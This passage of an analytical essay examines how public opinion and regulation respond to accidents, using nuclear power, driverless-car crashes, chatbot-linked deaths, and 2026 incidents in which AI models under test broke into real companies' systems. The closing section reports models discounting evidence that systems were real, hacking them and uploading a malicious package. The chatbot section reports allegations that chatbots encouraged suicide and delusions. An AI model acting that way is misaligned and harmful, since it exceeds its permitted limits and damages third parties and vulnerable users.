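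They then studied containment buildings in more detail, and found that their cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the rise came from safety staff and inspections interrupting the work, about 30% from research and development, and the remaining 40% or so from worsening performance on site that wasn't directly due to regulatory requirements. These categories are rough. Companies' new quality assurance programmes were counted as research and development, although regulators had prompted them, so regulation's full share is probably above 30%. The 30% attributed to safety staff and inspections doesn't measure how much Three Mile Island affected the price of a reactor, because four fifths of the increase came after 1987 and containment construction made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost.

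Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers building nuclear plants installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete fell by half, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing makes the 1979 Three Mile Island accident a likely cause. Yet in a survey at six plants, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27% of their unproductive time, and those shortages had little to do with safety rules.

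The accident can explain much of what happened to half-built plants and some of the later cancellations, but little of the collapse in orders, which came before it. The rules adopted after the accident may have made it harder to start new plants, but few utilities wanted to for most of the following decades.

### Five attempts at reversal

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is a useful check on this account, because its owners have restarted it once and plan to do so again. It returned to service in 1985, six years after the accident at the other reactor, and closed in September 2019, although it was licensed to run until 2034. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons American plants were retiring. Its owner, Constellation, now wants to reopen it to power Microsoft's data centres. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile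 Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) reports that regulators expect it to produce electricity by the middle of 2027. Federal officials finished their environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Larson's *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (2026) describes efforts to restart two other closed American plants.

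| Decision | What was left to reverse | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, 2019 | An intact plant | Restart due in 2027 |
| Japan's shutdown, 2011–12 | 33 usable reactors and no ban | 15 restarted by early 2026 |
| Belgium's phase-out law, 2003 | Two reactors that could keep running | Law repealed in 2025, both reactors to run until 2035 |
| Germany's phase-out, 2011 | Closed plants, many partly dismantled | Not reversed |
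| American licensing rules | A working regulator and industry | Large parts rewritten in 2026 |

The owners of Japan's 54 reactors permanently closed 21 of them but maintained most of the others. Safety reviews, lawsuits and local objections delayed restarts for years, but in January 2026 even TEPCO, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at another plant.

Belgium's parliament repealed the country's nuclear phase-out by a large majority in May 2025, after the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but by the end of that year five of its seven reactors had closed. The repeal made new reactors legal but did not bring the closed ones back into service.

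Germany had one easy chance to reverse its nuclear phase-out, during the same crisis, when its last three reactors were still running. It extended their operation by only three and a half months, until April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since called the phase-out a strategic mistake, but by then owners were well into dismantling their plants. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

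In the United States, the ADVANCE Act passed with support from both parties, and President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to overhaul its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as 23 November 2026. In July the agency proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks may be the most consequential in a generation. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the first major change to reactor regulations under the order came on 22 October, about a month before the deadline, and it lets companies use test results from government demonstration reactors. A week later the agency set a target of about a year for most contested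 hearings, which had often taken several years.

Some rules that governments undo were never cases of lock-in. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that on 12 November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and the most important safety questions. The committee predates all three accidents. If it was catching mistakes that nobody else would have caught, narrowing its work is the opposite error to lock-in, and because meltdowns are rare, that error could go unnoticed for decades.

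The legal form of these decisions mattered less than whether the reactors were still intact and whether someone wanted their electricity enough to pay for the work needed to run them. Belgium repealed its phase-out law. Japan had no such law, yet it took more than a decade to restart fewer than half of its remaining reactors. Public support for nuclear power had also recovered in several of these countries, but in Germany the recovery would have come too late to reverse the closures.

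### A checklist for a proposed AI rule

Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* makes the usual argument that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and bring burdensome rules, as happened to nuclear power. It cites a statistical association between Three Mile Island and a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but reactors were already being cancelled before the accident, so the fall is hard to attribute to it. The article recommends a central system for reporting AI incidents, so that officials can aim safeguards at specific risks instead of restricting everything. This recommendation doesn't depend on the 72% figure, and a reporting duty is also easy to repeal.

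Four questions help to judge how hard any other proposal would be to undo.

| Question | Easier to undo | Harder to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Does it expire, or must someone review it? | It lapses after a year unless legislators renew it | It has no end date |
| Who must prove what? | The company must meet a list of conditions | The company must prove that its system will never do harm |
| Does it destroy capacity? | The company keeps the model and the staff | The company must delete the model or close the laboratory |
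| Can the activity move abroad? | Developers and customers stay | They leave and build up elsewhere |

If a rule has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its critics needing one to remove it. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule* (2026) describes how the nuclear regulator has begun attaching conditional expiry dates to some of its regulations. The European Union's AI Act uses a weaker device, an annual review in which the European Commission considers whether to change the list of banned practices. Reviews can become a formality, and an expiry date can end a useful rule when legislators are busy with something else, so a forecaster should check whether anyone has a reason to press for a serious review or for renewal.

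How hard a rule is to undo depends partly on what must be proved and who must prove it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The authority then listed its requirements, including giving users more information and checking their ages, and ChatGPT was back within about a month. No company could have met a demand to prove that its chatbot would never mishandle anyone's data. The burden of proof can also fall on the regulator. Pielke would require a regulator to find a substantial hazard before changing the design of a half-built reactor. Since the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to show that many such changes are worth their cost, but not those it considers necessary for adequate protection.

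Software differs from reactors most in how easily capacity can be restored after a shutdown. A developer can store a model on a few disks and switch it back on years later, so a suspension need not be as hard to undo as the demolition of reactors in Germany. Staff, customers and computing power are harder to recover, because engineers take other jobs, customers move to a rival, and the owner of a data centre rents the chips to someone else. A model that has been off for two years may also be too outdated to sell, even if it still works perfectly.

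A nuclear plant can't be moved to another country, but an AI company can serve customers from abroad. If a country bans a service and its residents keep using a foreign version, the country loses the industry but keeps most of the risk. Pressure from departing companies may lead to a quick repeal, but the companies may not come back. Large data centres are harder to move because they need land, chips and a lot of electricity, so a rule on training the biggest models is harder to escape than one on running a small chatbot.

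Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and a legislature considers two bills in response. The first would suspend such agents in hospitals for six months, renewable by a vote, and let each developer return sooner by passing a set of tests. The second would ban them permanently and order developers to delete the models. The first bill could be far too strict and still do limited damage. The second would need much better evidence, because if the legislature changed its mind, it would have to wait for someone to rebuild the systems.

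Doing nothing can also be hard to reverse. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do, and hardest once people depend on it. AI has an extreme version of this problem because anyone can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once a developer publishes them. A government can lift a ban on publishing weights later, but it can't recall every copy people have already downloaded.

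## Checking the method on driverless cars and chatbots

Driverless cars and chatbots have the longest public record of serious AI incidents. The psychometric model predicts different reactions to them because a driverless car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with it, whereas nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot has chosen to. Both usually hurt one person at a time, so the model predicts that neither will cause as much dread as a nuclear reactor.

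### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

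A paid operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

In the first week, the crash would have scored about 7 out of 10 on the scoring sheet, one point below Three Mile Island. The victim was identifiable (2 points), and nobody outside Uber could explain why the car hadn't braked (2). The other three questions get a point each. For example, the local police chief suggested that any driver would have struggled to avoid Herzberg, while engineers who watched the police video said that the sensors should have detected her. The nuclear base rates for a domestic accident would suggest that opinion worsens by 10 to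 30 points and that about half of that change remains after a year.

Some alarm was justified. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven perhaps three million miles. If the test cars had been as safe as ordinary cars, the chance of a death by then would have been between 3% and 4%. The crash was therefore considerable evidence against Uber's cars, but much weaker evidence against other companies' cars.

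The motoring organisation AAA regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that 78% said yes in early 2017 and 63% that December. *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (AAA, 2018) puts the figure at 73% after the crash. *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (AAA, 2019) puts it at 71% in January 2019, so eight points of the ten-point rise remained.

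Both results fall within the forecast ranges, though the first barely does. But fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017 without any comparable event, and even after the crash it was lower than at the start of 2017. Insurance Journal (2018) points out that a Tesla driver also died in a crash in California in March 2018, so the rise may not be due to the Uber crash alone.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let other companies continue. Two weeks after the crash, California began accepting applications to test cars with nobody inside, under rules it had already approved. Toyota and Nvidia briefly paused their tests, but Waymo, Google's sister company, started a paid service near Phoenix that December. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh the same month, then sold its driverless car division in 2020.

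The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. The regulator kept such plans voluntary, though in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. A compulsory plan would have been a small demand given what the crash had revealed about Uber, so the regulator's response looks more like underreaction than overreaction.

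### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made it pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise first told reporters only that its car had braked hard. Based on what the public knew then, the crash would have scored about 3, with one point each because the victim was unnamed, firefighters had to lift the car off her, and the fire department had already complained about driverless taxis. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding footage of the car dragging the victim. Cruise said it had shown officials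 the whole video. Its own lawyers later investigated and found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the playback and that staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. The conflicting accounts would have added two points and the newly puzzling cause one, doubling the score to 6.

Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal officials. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money the taxis needed.

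Waymo's cars kept running on the same streets. In March 2024, five months after the crash, California let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. The experiments on how people generalise from one AI failure suggest that Waymo should have suffered too. Regulators may have treated the companies differently because they knew far more than the participants in those experiments, and because they objected mainly to what Cruise had told them.

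Public opinion didn't clearly worsen either. The table compares YouGov's poll from three weeks before the crash with its polls from 14 months after the crash and later, in YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). The first enthusiasm figure comes from The Hill's *Americans more likely to embrace driverless cars, but still skeptical*.

| American adults who… | Sept 2023 | Late 2024 | Sept 2025 | May 2026 |
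|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are worried about driverless cars | 76% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 68% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| Oppose driverless taxis in their town | 56% | 54% | 58% | 51% |
| Are enthusiastic about the technology | 26% | 35% | 25% | 32% |

Worry was six points lower 14 months after the crash than before it, a drop slightly larger than the margin of error of about five points. AAA's figures also show no lasting rise. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reports that 66% of drivers were afraid in January 2024, three months after the crash, compared with 68% a year earlier. Neither series would show a jump that faded before January.

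The larger change in AAA's series came before the Cruise crash. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that fear of driverless cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. AAA attributed such worries to well-publicised crashes involving the technology already in people's cars, most of which still need a driver. This fear may therefore depend as much on frequent stories about partly automated cars as on one notorious crash.

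### Has the fear lasted?

Most Americans are still uneasy about driverless cars. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). AAA's measure of fear had fallen to 61% by January 2025 (Burnett, *AAA poll shows persistent US distrust of autonomous vehicles*). That figure can't be compared with the 73% after Tempe, because AAA changed its method in 2021 and earlier results are not comparable, according to its *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*.

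In the last week of April 2018, weeks after the Tempe crash, Gallup asked people whether they would be willing to own or lease a driverless car (Gallup, 2018). It asked again in October 2025, and 19% were willing both times. If the crash had caused only a temporary scare, more people should have been willing by 2025. The crash could have had a lasting effect, but people could also have been reluctant for reasons that had little to do with it.

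The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports a decline over a longer period. It draws on annual surveys of about 2,000 people and analyses the answers of drivers who said they understood at least something about automation. Their trust in the most automated cars fell, as did their comfort with driverless taxis. But they became more comfortable with fully automated trains, so the decline was not a general turn against automation. Trains run on fixed tracks, and airports have had driverless ones for decades.

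The foundation also had answers from 316 drivers who had been surveyed more than once. Of those who had preferred full automation in 2019 or 2020, 57% wanted less automation by 2024 or 2025, and nearly half of those who had preferred no automation now wanted some. People who start at either end of a scale can only move towards the middle, so ordinary inconsistency in their answers could produce both results, even if drivers had not become disillusioned.

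People who have ridden in a driverless car are much less afraid of them. In Pew's survey, 40% of these people said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. A University of Texas survey of 8,567 people, published by the TBD National Center, found that previous experience was the strongest predictor of comfort. But nervous people are less likely to book a ride, so these comparisons exaggerate the effect of riding in one.

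San Francisco offers a partial check, because people there see driverless taxis every day whether they ride in them or not. Mass Transit reports a poll of 1,077 registered voters in which 42% considered the cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively. That is favourable for the city where the Cruise crash happened, though San Franciscans may have been unusually open to new technology to begin with. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates, doubted the cars' safety.

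None of this stopped the services from growing. By spring 2026 Waymo was offering rides in 11 cities, according to Gizmodo, even though 51% of Americans opposed driverless taxis in their own town and 71% wanted more regulation. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. A company like Waymo can grow by serving the minority who are willing to ride, which a nuclear plant can't do because everyone nearby shares its risk.

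Opposition could matter more where driverless cars haven't arrived. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Torontonians would accept tests only with a human driver at the wheel. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texans, who already have driverless services, support the technology but want stronger safety standards.

### Do people judge machines more harshly?

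Polls can't show whether people object to the machine or to the harm it does. Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu (2019) separated the two in *Machines versus Humans*, using five experiments with 1,267 participants. Participants read about a traffic crash and judged how severe and how acceptable it was. The versions differed only in whether a person or a machine was driving. Participants tended to judge the crash as more severe when a machine was driving, whether the crash injured or killed someone and even when another road user had caused it.

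Liu and colleagues attributed this to feelings people already had. Participants who felt more negative about self-driving cars reacted more negatively to the crash, and then judged it more harshly. The psychometric model would predict something close to this, since an existing fear affects how people read the news. But like the experiments on generalising, these experiments recorded immediate reactions to a written story. They don't show that anyone would refuse a cheap ride in a self-driving car a month later.

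Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) asked how safe driverless cars would have to be. Their paper has the same main title as the 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* In three preregistered studies with 4,566 people, they found that many would not switch to a driverless car unless it was extremely safe. One reason was that people demanded more safety from an algorithm than from a human driver. Another was that most thought they drove better than average.

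The second reason can lead people to reject a car that would save lives. Suppose 100 drivers each believe they are safer than 75 of the others. A car safer than 74 of the 100 would be an improvement for those 74, yet all 100 would turn it down. Shariff and colleagues found both biases hard to overcome, and suggested that companies might do better to advertise something other than safety.

YouGov's May 2026 poll suggests that overconfidence is the smaller of the two problems. When asked which was safer to ride in, 72% chose a car they drove themselves and 8% chose a driverless one. When the human driver was an average person instead, 65% still chose the human-driven car. So most people would distrust the driverless car even if they didn't think they were unusually good drivers.

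Whether this distrust is an overreaction depends on the accident record. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Human drivers would have caused less than one death over that distance, so it was too short to compare deaths. In May 2026 more Americans expected widespread driverless cars to increase traffic casualties (34%) than to reduce them (21%). If the injury figures hold as the cars spread, those 34% are making a factual mistake of the kind Sunstein described. A pedestrian's objection to being part of a company's experiment is a separate complaint that crash statistics can't settle.

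### Deaths and delusions linked to chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. Later suits alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions in adults, including a man who killed his mother.

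Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for younger users. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several cases in January 2026.

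Counting deaths among users can't show that a chatbot caused them. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so if they resembled the rest of the world, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The conversations are better evidence because they can show how a chatbot responded to a person in danger. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so even a small flaw in how the chatbot responds to them could do a lot of harm.

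The model predicts a muted public reaction because chatbots are familiar, people choose to use them, and the deaths happen one at a time. Use did keep growing. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025, and that number doubled over the next eight months, during which the Raine lawsuit was filed. Pew's national measure of concern about AI stayed flat.

The rise in concern that Pew found among adults under 30 is harder to reconcile with the prediction. The deaths may have contributed, but worries about jobs may have too, and Pew's question doesn't distinguish between them.

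Legislators responded as if the public were concerned. New York's law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law in October 2025, less than a year after Garcia's lawsuit. It also protects minors, for example with a reminder every three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

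On the same day, Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of causing certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The bill would have come close to requiring proof that nothing would go wrong, and Newsom feared it would amount to a ban for minors. The law he signed instead gives companies a list of duties they can carry out. These duties cost little to meet and are easy to repeal, so they don't look excessive even to someone who thinks chatbots caused few of the deaths.

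Companies moved too. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November.

### Why lawmakers acted

The victims' age is the obvious explanation, and an earlier case gives it some support. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. The story made international news but led to no law on companion chatbots. The Setzer case involved a similar product and the same kind of harm, but the victim was a child.

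The two cases differ in other ways. Far more people used chatbots than driverless cars by late 2024, and American reporters and legislators could read long extracts from Garcia's son's conversations in her suit. The new laws don't fit the explanation perfectly, because New York's requirements and California's suicide precautions also protect adults.

Having an identifiable company to blame probably helped, but it can't be enough, since the Belgian case had one too. The company's identity may matter more for the kind of response. Arizona suspended only Uber and California suspended only Cruise, because officials could point to what that one operator had done wrong. Families made similar allegations about different chatbots, and legislators wrote rules for all of them.

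Lawmakers could also adapt the bills that states had spent years working on to protect children on social media. Many parents who feared social media were ready to fear chatbots too. A few grieving parents, including Garcia and Adam Raine's father, testified before the US Senate in September 2025, and their campaign could succeed without a change in the national average.

A defender of the model could reply that it was applied to the wrong people. A teenager chooses to use a chatbot, but for the parent the risk is involuntary, hard to observe and hard to control. This explanation is sensible, and a survey could test it by asking parents and teenagers to rate the same product. But without such ratings from before the lawsuits, the explanation is post hoc, and similar reasoning could reconcile the model with almost any result.

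### Which predictions held

| Prediction | Driverless cars | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident raises public fear | Held after Tempe, no lasting rise after Cruise | No national rise was predicted, and none appeared |
| Much of any rise remains a year later | Held after Tempe, on one poll series | Nothing to test |
| One company's failure hurts its competitors | Mostly failed | Held for regulation, not for use |
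| Low dread leads to a mild government response | Roughly held | Failed, with new laws within a year |

The psychometric ratings predicted the level of public unease best and government action worst. In both fields, details of the case predicted government action better: whether a company had misled a regulator, whether the victims were children and whether a bill already existed.

The polls don't show how Americans felt in the weeks after the Cruise dragging became public, because none of these series includes a survey from then. They also can't show whether the chatbot deaths turned young adults against AI. To find out, a pollster would have had to interview the same young adults before and after August 2025 and ask about suicide and jobs separately.

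## Worked example: the AI break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of real companies, in several cases during tests that were meant to be simulations. Pollsters asked Americans the same question about AI in March and late September. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the September result in June and checked it three months later, which the polls on the Cruise crash and the chatbot deaths did not allow.

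### What happened from July to October

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. It had been testing how well the models could attack computer networks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers get ready-made code. Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the configuration error. It concluded that they had come across evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

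Other companies had similar incidents. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a break-in during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's model had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

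OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, reports a broader pause in training and evaluation of the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

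By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to slow development of the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the industry's own leaders were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump resisted one because China might gain an advantage.

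### The forecast as it would have looked in June

The forecaster first needs an outcome that someone will measure again. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 American adults, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite. In April 2025, 44% had expected more harm. The forecaster then predicts the share who will expect more harm in the first Quinnipiac poll after an incident.

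Nobody in June knew what the incident would be, so the next step is to adopt a rule that the forecaster will score whatever happens on the five-question sheet and use the nuclear base rates only if the score is near the top. The break-ins unfolded over two months, so the score depends on when the forecaster fills in the sheet.

| Question | Early August | Late September | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
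| Are there visible victims? | 1 | 1 | The attacked companies were real, but nobody was physically hurt |
| Does the system seem out of control? | 1 | 1 | Models reached systems that their testers never meant them to reach |
| Is the cause poorly understood? | 1 | 2 | A configuration error seemed to explain much of it until more companies reported break-ins |
| Had anyone warned of it? | 1 | 1 | Researchers had warned about such agents, but only in general terms |
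| Do official accounts conflict? | 0 | 2 | Company leaders wanted to slow down and the president didn't |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** | |

The early score equals that of the Replit database incident, and the best forecast for an incident with that score is almost no change. The later score equals that of the Uber crash in Tempe and is one point below that of Three Mile Island. A forecaster who followed the advice to rescore as findings came out would have replaced the forecast of almost no change with a worse one based on the later score.

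Going by the nuclear base rate, a major accident in a country first shifts public opinion there by 10 to 30 points, most likely about 15, which is roughly the shift after Three Mile Island. Adding 15 points to the March figure gives 70%, with a range of 65% to 85%.

Two other forecasts were reasonable. These models attacked hardly any Americans' computers, so the break-ins might resemble an accident abroad more than one at home. The most likely shift would then be 5 points, to 60%. Or the forecaster could have ignored incidents and extended the trend. The share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points in a little over 11 months, so six more months at that rate would take it to 61%.

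### How the forecasts did

Quinnipiac University Poll released a second report titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 September 2026. This time, 53% of respondents expected more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm.

| Forecast | Predicted share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 55% | 2 points |
| Accident abroad | 60% | 7 points |
| Trend continues | 61% | 8 points |
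| Major accident at home | 70% | 17 points |

Sampling error can't account for the gap between the nuclear forecast and the polls. The two polls had margins of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the change between them is about 4.8 points (the square root of 3.3² + 3.5²). The true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. Even the forecasts of a five- or six-point rise are just outside that range.

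Forecasts stated as probabilities can be compared with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose one forecaster trusted the score of 7 and gave a 90% chance that the share would rise by at least five points, while another trusted the score of 4 and gave 10%. If the share didn't rise that much, the first gets 0.81 and the second gets 0.01. A single event can't show which of them is the better forecaster, because someone who says 10% about everything would also get 0.01.

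Nobody wrote these forecasts down in June, and anyone who scores the break-ins now already knows that the poll stayed flat. There were also good reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison beforehand. After Three Mile Island, Harris asked a policy question, whether to build more reactors, while Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives. Someone can think that AI companies run reckless tests and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work.

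The break-ins also did little visible harm. No town lost electricity, and the evening news showed no families leaving their homes. Since 55% of people already expected AI to do more harm than good, a 15-point rise in six months would have required a third of the remaining 45% to change their minds.

### Did other fears rise?

Most of the poll figures from September can't show a change in public opinion, because no earlier poll had asked the same questions. Headlines from that month nevertheless suggest that the country had become much more frightened. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article about a Politico poll, is one example.

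The table below compares the September figures with earlier ones. All but four are from Quinnipiac. The September figure on pace is from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The earlier figure on pace is from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the earlier one on survival is from YouGov, and the earlier one on trust is from *National AI Toplines* (2025), an online poll for the campaign group Demand Progress.

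| Subject | Nearest earlier figure | September 2026 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 55% expect more harm than good | 53% | Yes |
| Data centers | 65% oppose one in their community | 72% | Yes |
| Pace | About 60% of voters say the *use* of AI is moving too quickly | 64% of adults say its *development* is too fast | No |
| Human survival | 41% worry that "a technology" will end the human race | 73% worry that future AI could threaten human survival | No |
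| Trust | Apparently about 70% of likely voters distrust AI companies on safety | 74% have little or no trust in the companies' leaders | No |
| Safety rules | 74% say the government does too little to regulate AI | 86% want companies to have to meet independent safety standards | No |

Opposition to data centers is the only repeated measure that rose by more than the margin of error, and the break-ins are a poor explanation for the rise. In March, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use. Opposition was also already rising in the Annenberg surveys before any company disclosed a break-in.

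**Human extinction.** The apparent jump from 41% to 73% is mostly unusable because the questions differed. The earlier one was about any technology and the end of the human race, while the later one was about AI and a potential threat. Comparing the 73% with Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 80% of Americans said they were concerned about AI in general, would show a fall instead. Results also varied between polls within September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared two weeks before Quinnipiac's 73%.

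YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This is the best evidence that fear of extinction has grown, but the two polls were three years apart, so the break-ins could account for all or none of the 19-point rise among liberals.

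YouGov's respondents also come from an online panel that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such panels from its comparison of AI surveys because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. A bias that stays the same from year to year would partly cancel out of YouGov's trend, but nobody can be sure it has.

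In September, 77% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should either slow down (47%) or stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30%). A CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans favoured slowing AI but not stopping it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) had reported the previous December that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement, so the public seems to have held this view well before the break-ins gave people a new reason for it.

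The break-ins also did not make autonomous AI the public's main worry. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. There is no earlier poll result to compare with, and the share choosing AI agents may have been lower in the spring. Still, 33% is a modest share after two months of news about AI agents hacking companies.

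Average opinion can stay flat while the views of two groups diverge, as Kahan and Slovic warned. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

Much of this gap predates the break-ins. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points, compared with 24 on YouGov's question in September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* has the clearest example of the parties changing places. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.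 Overall confidence hardly moved from 46%, so a forecaster who watched only the total would have missed both shifts.

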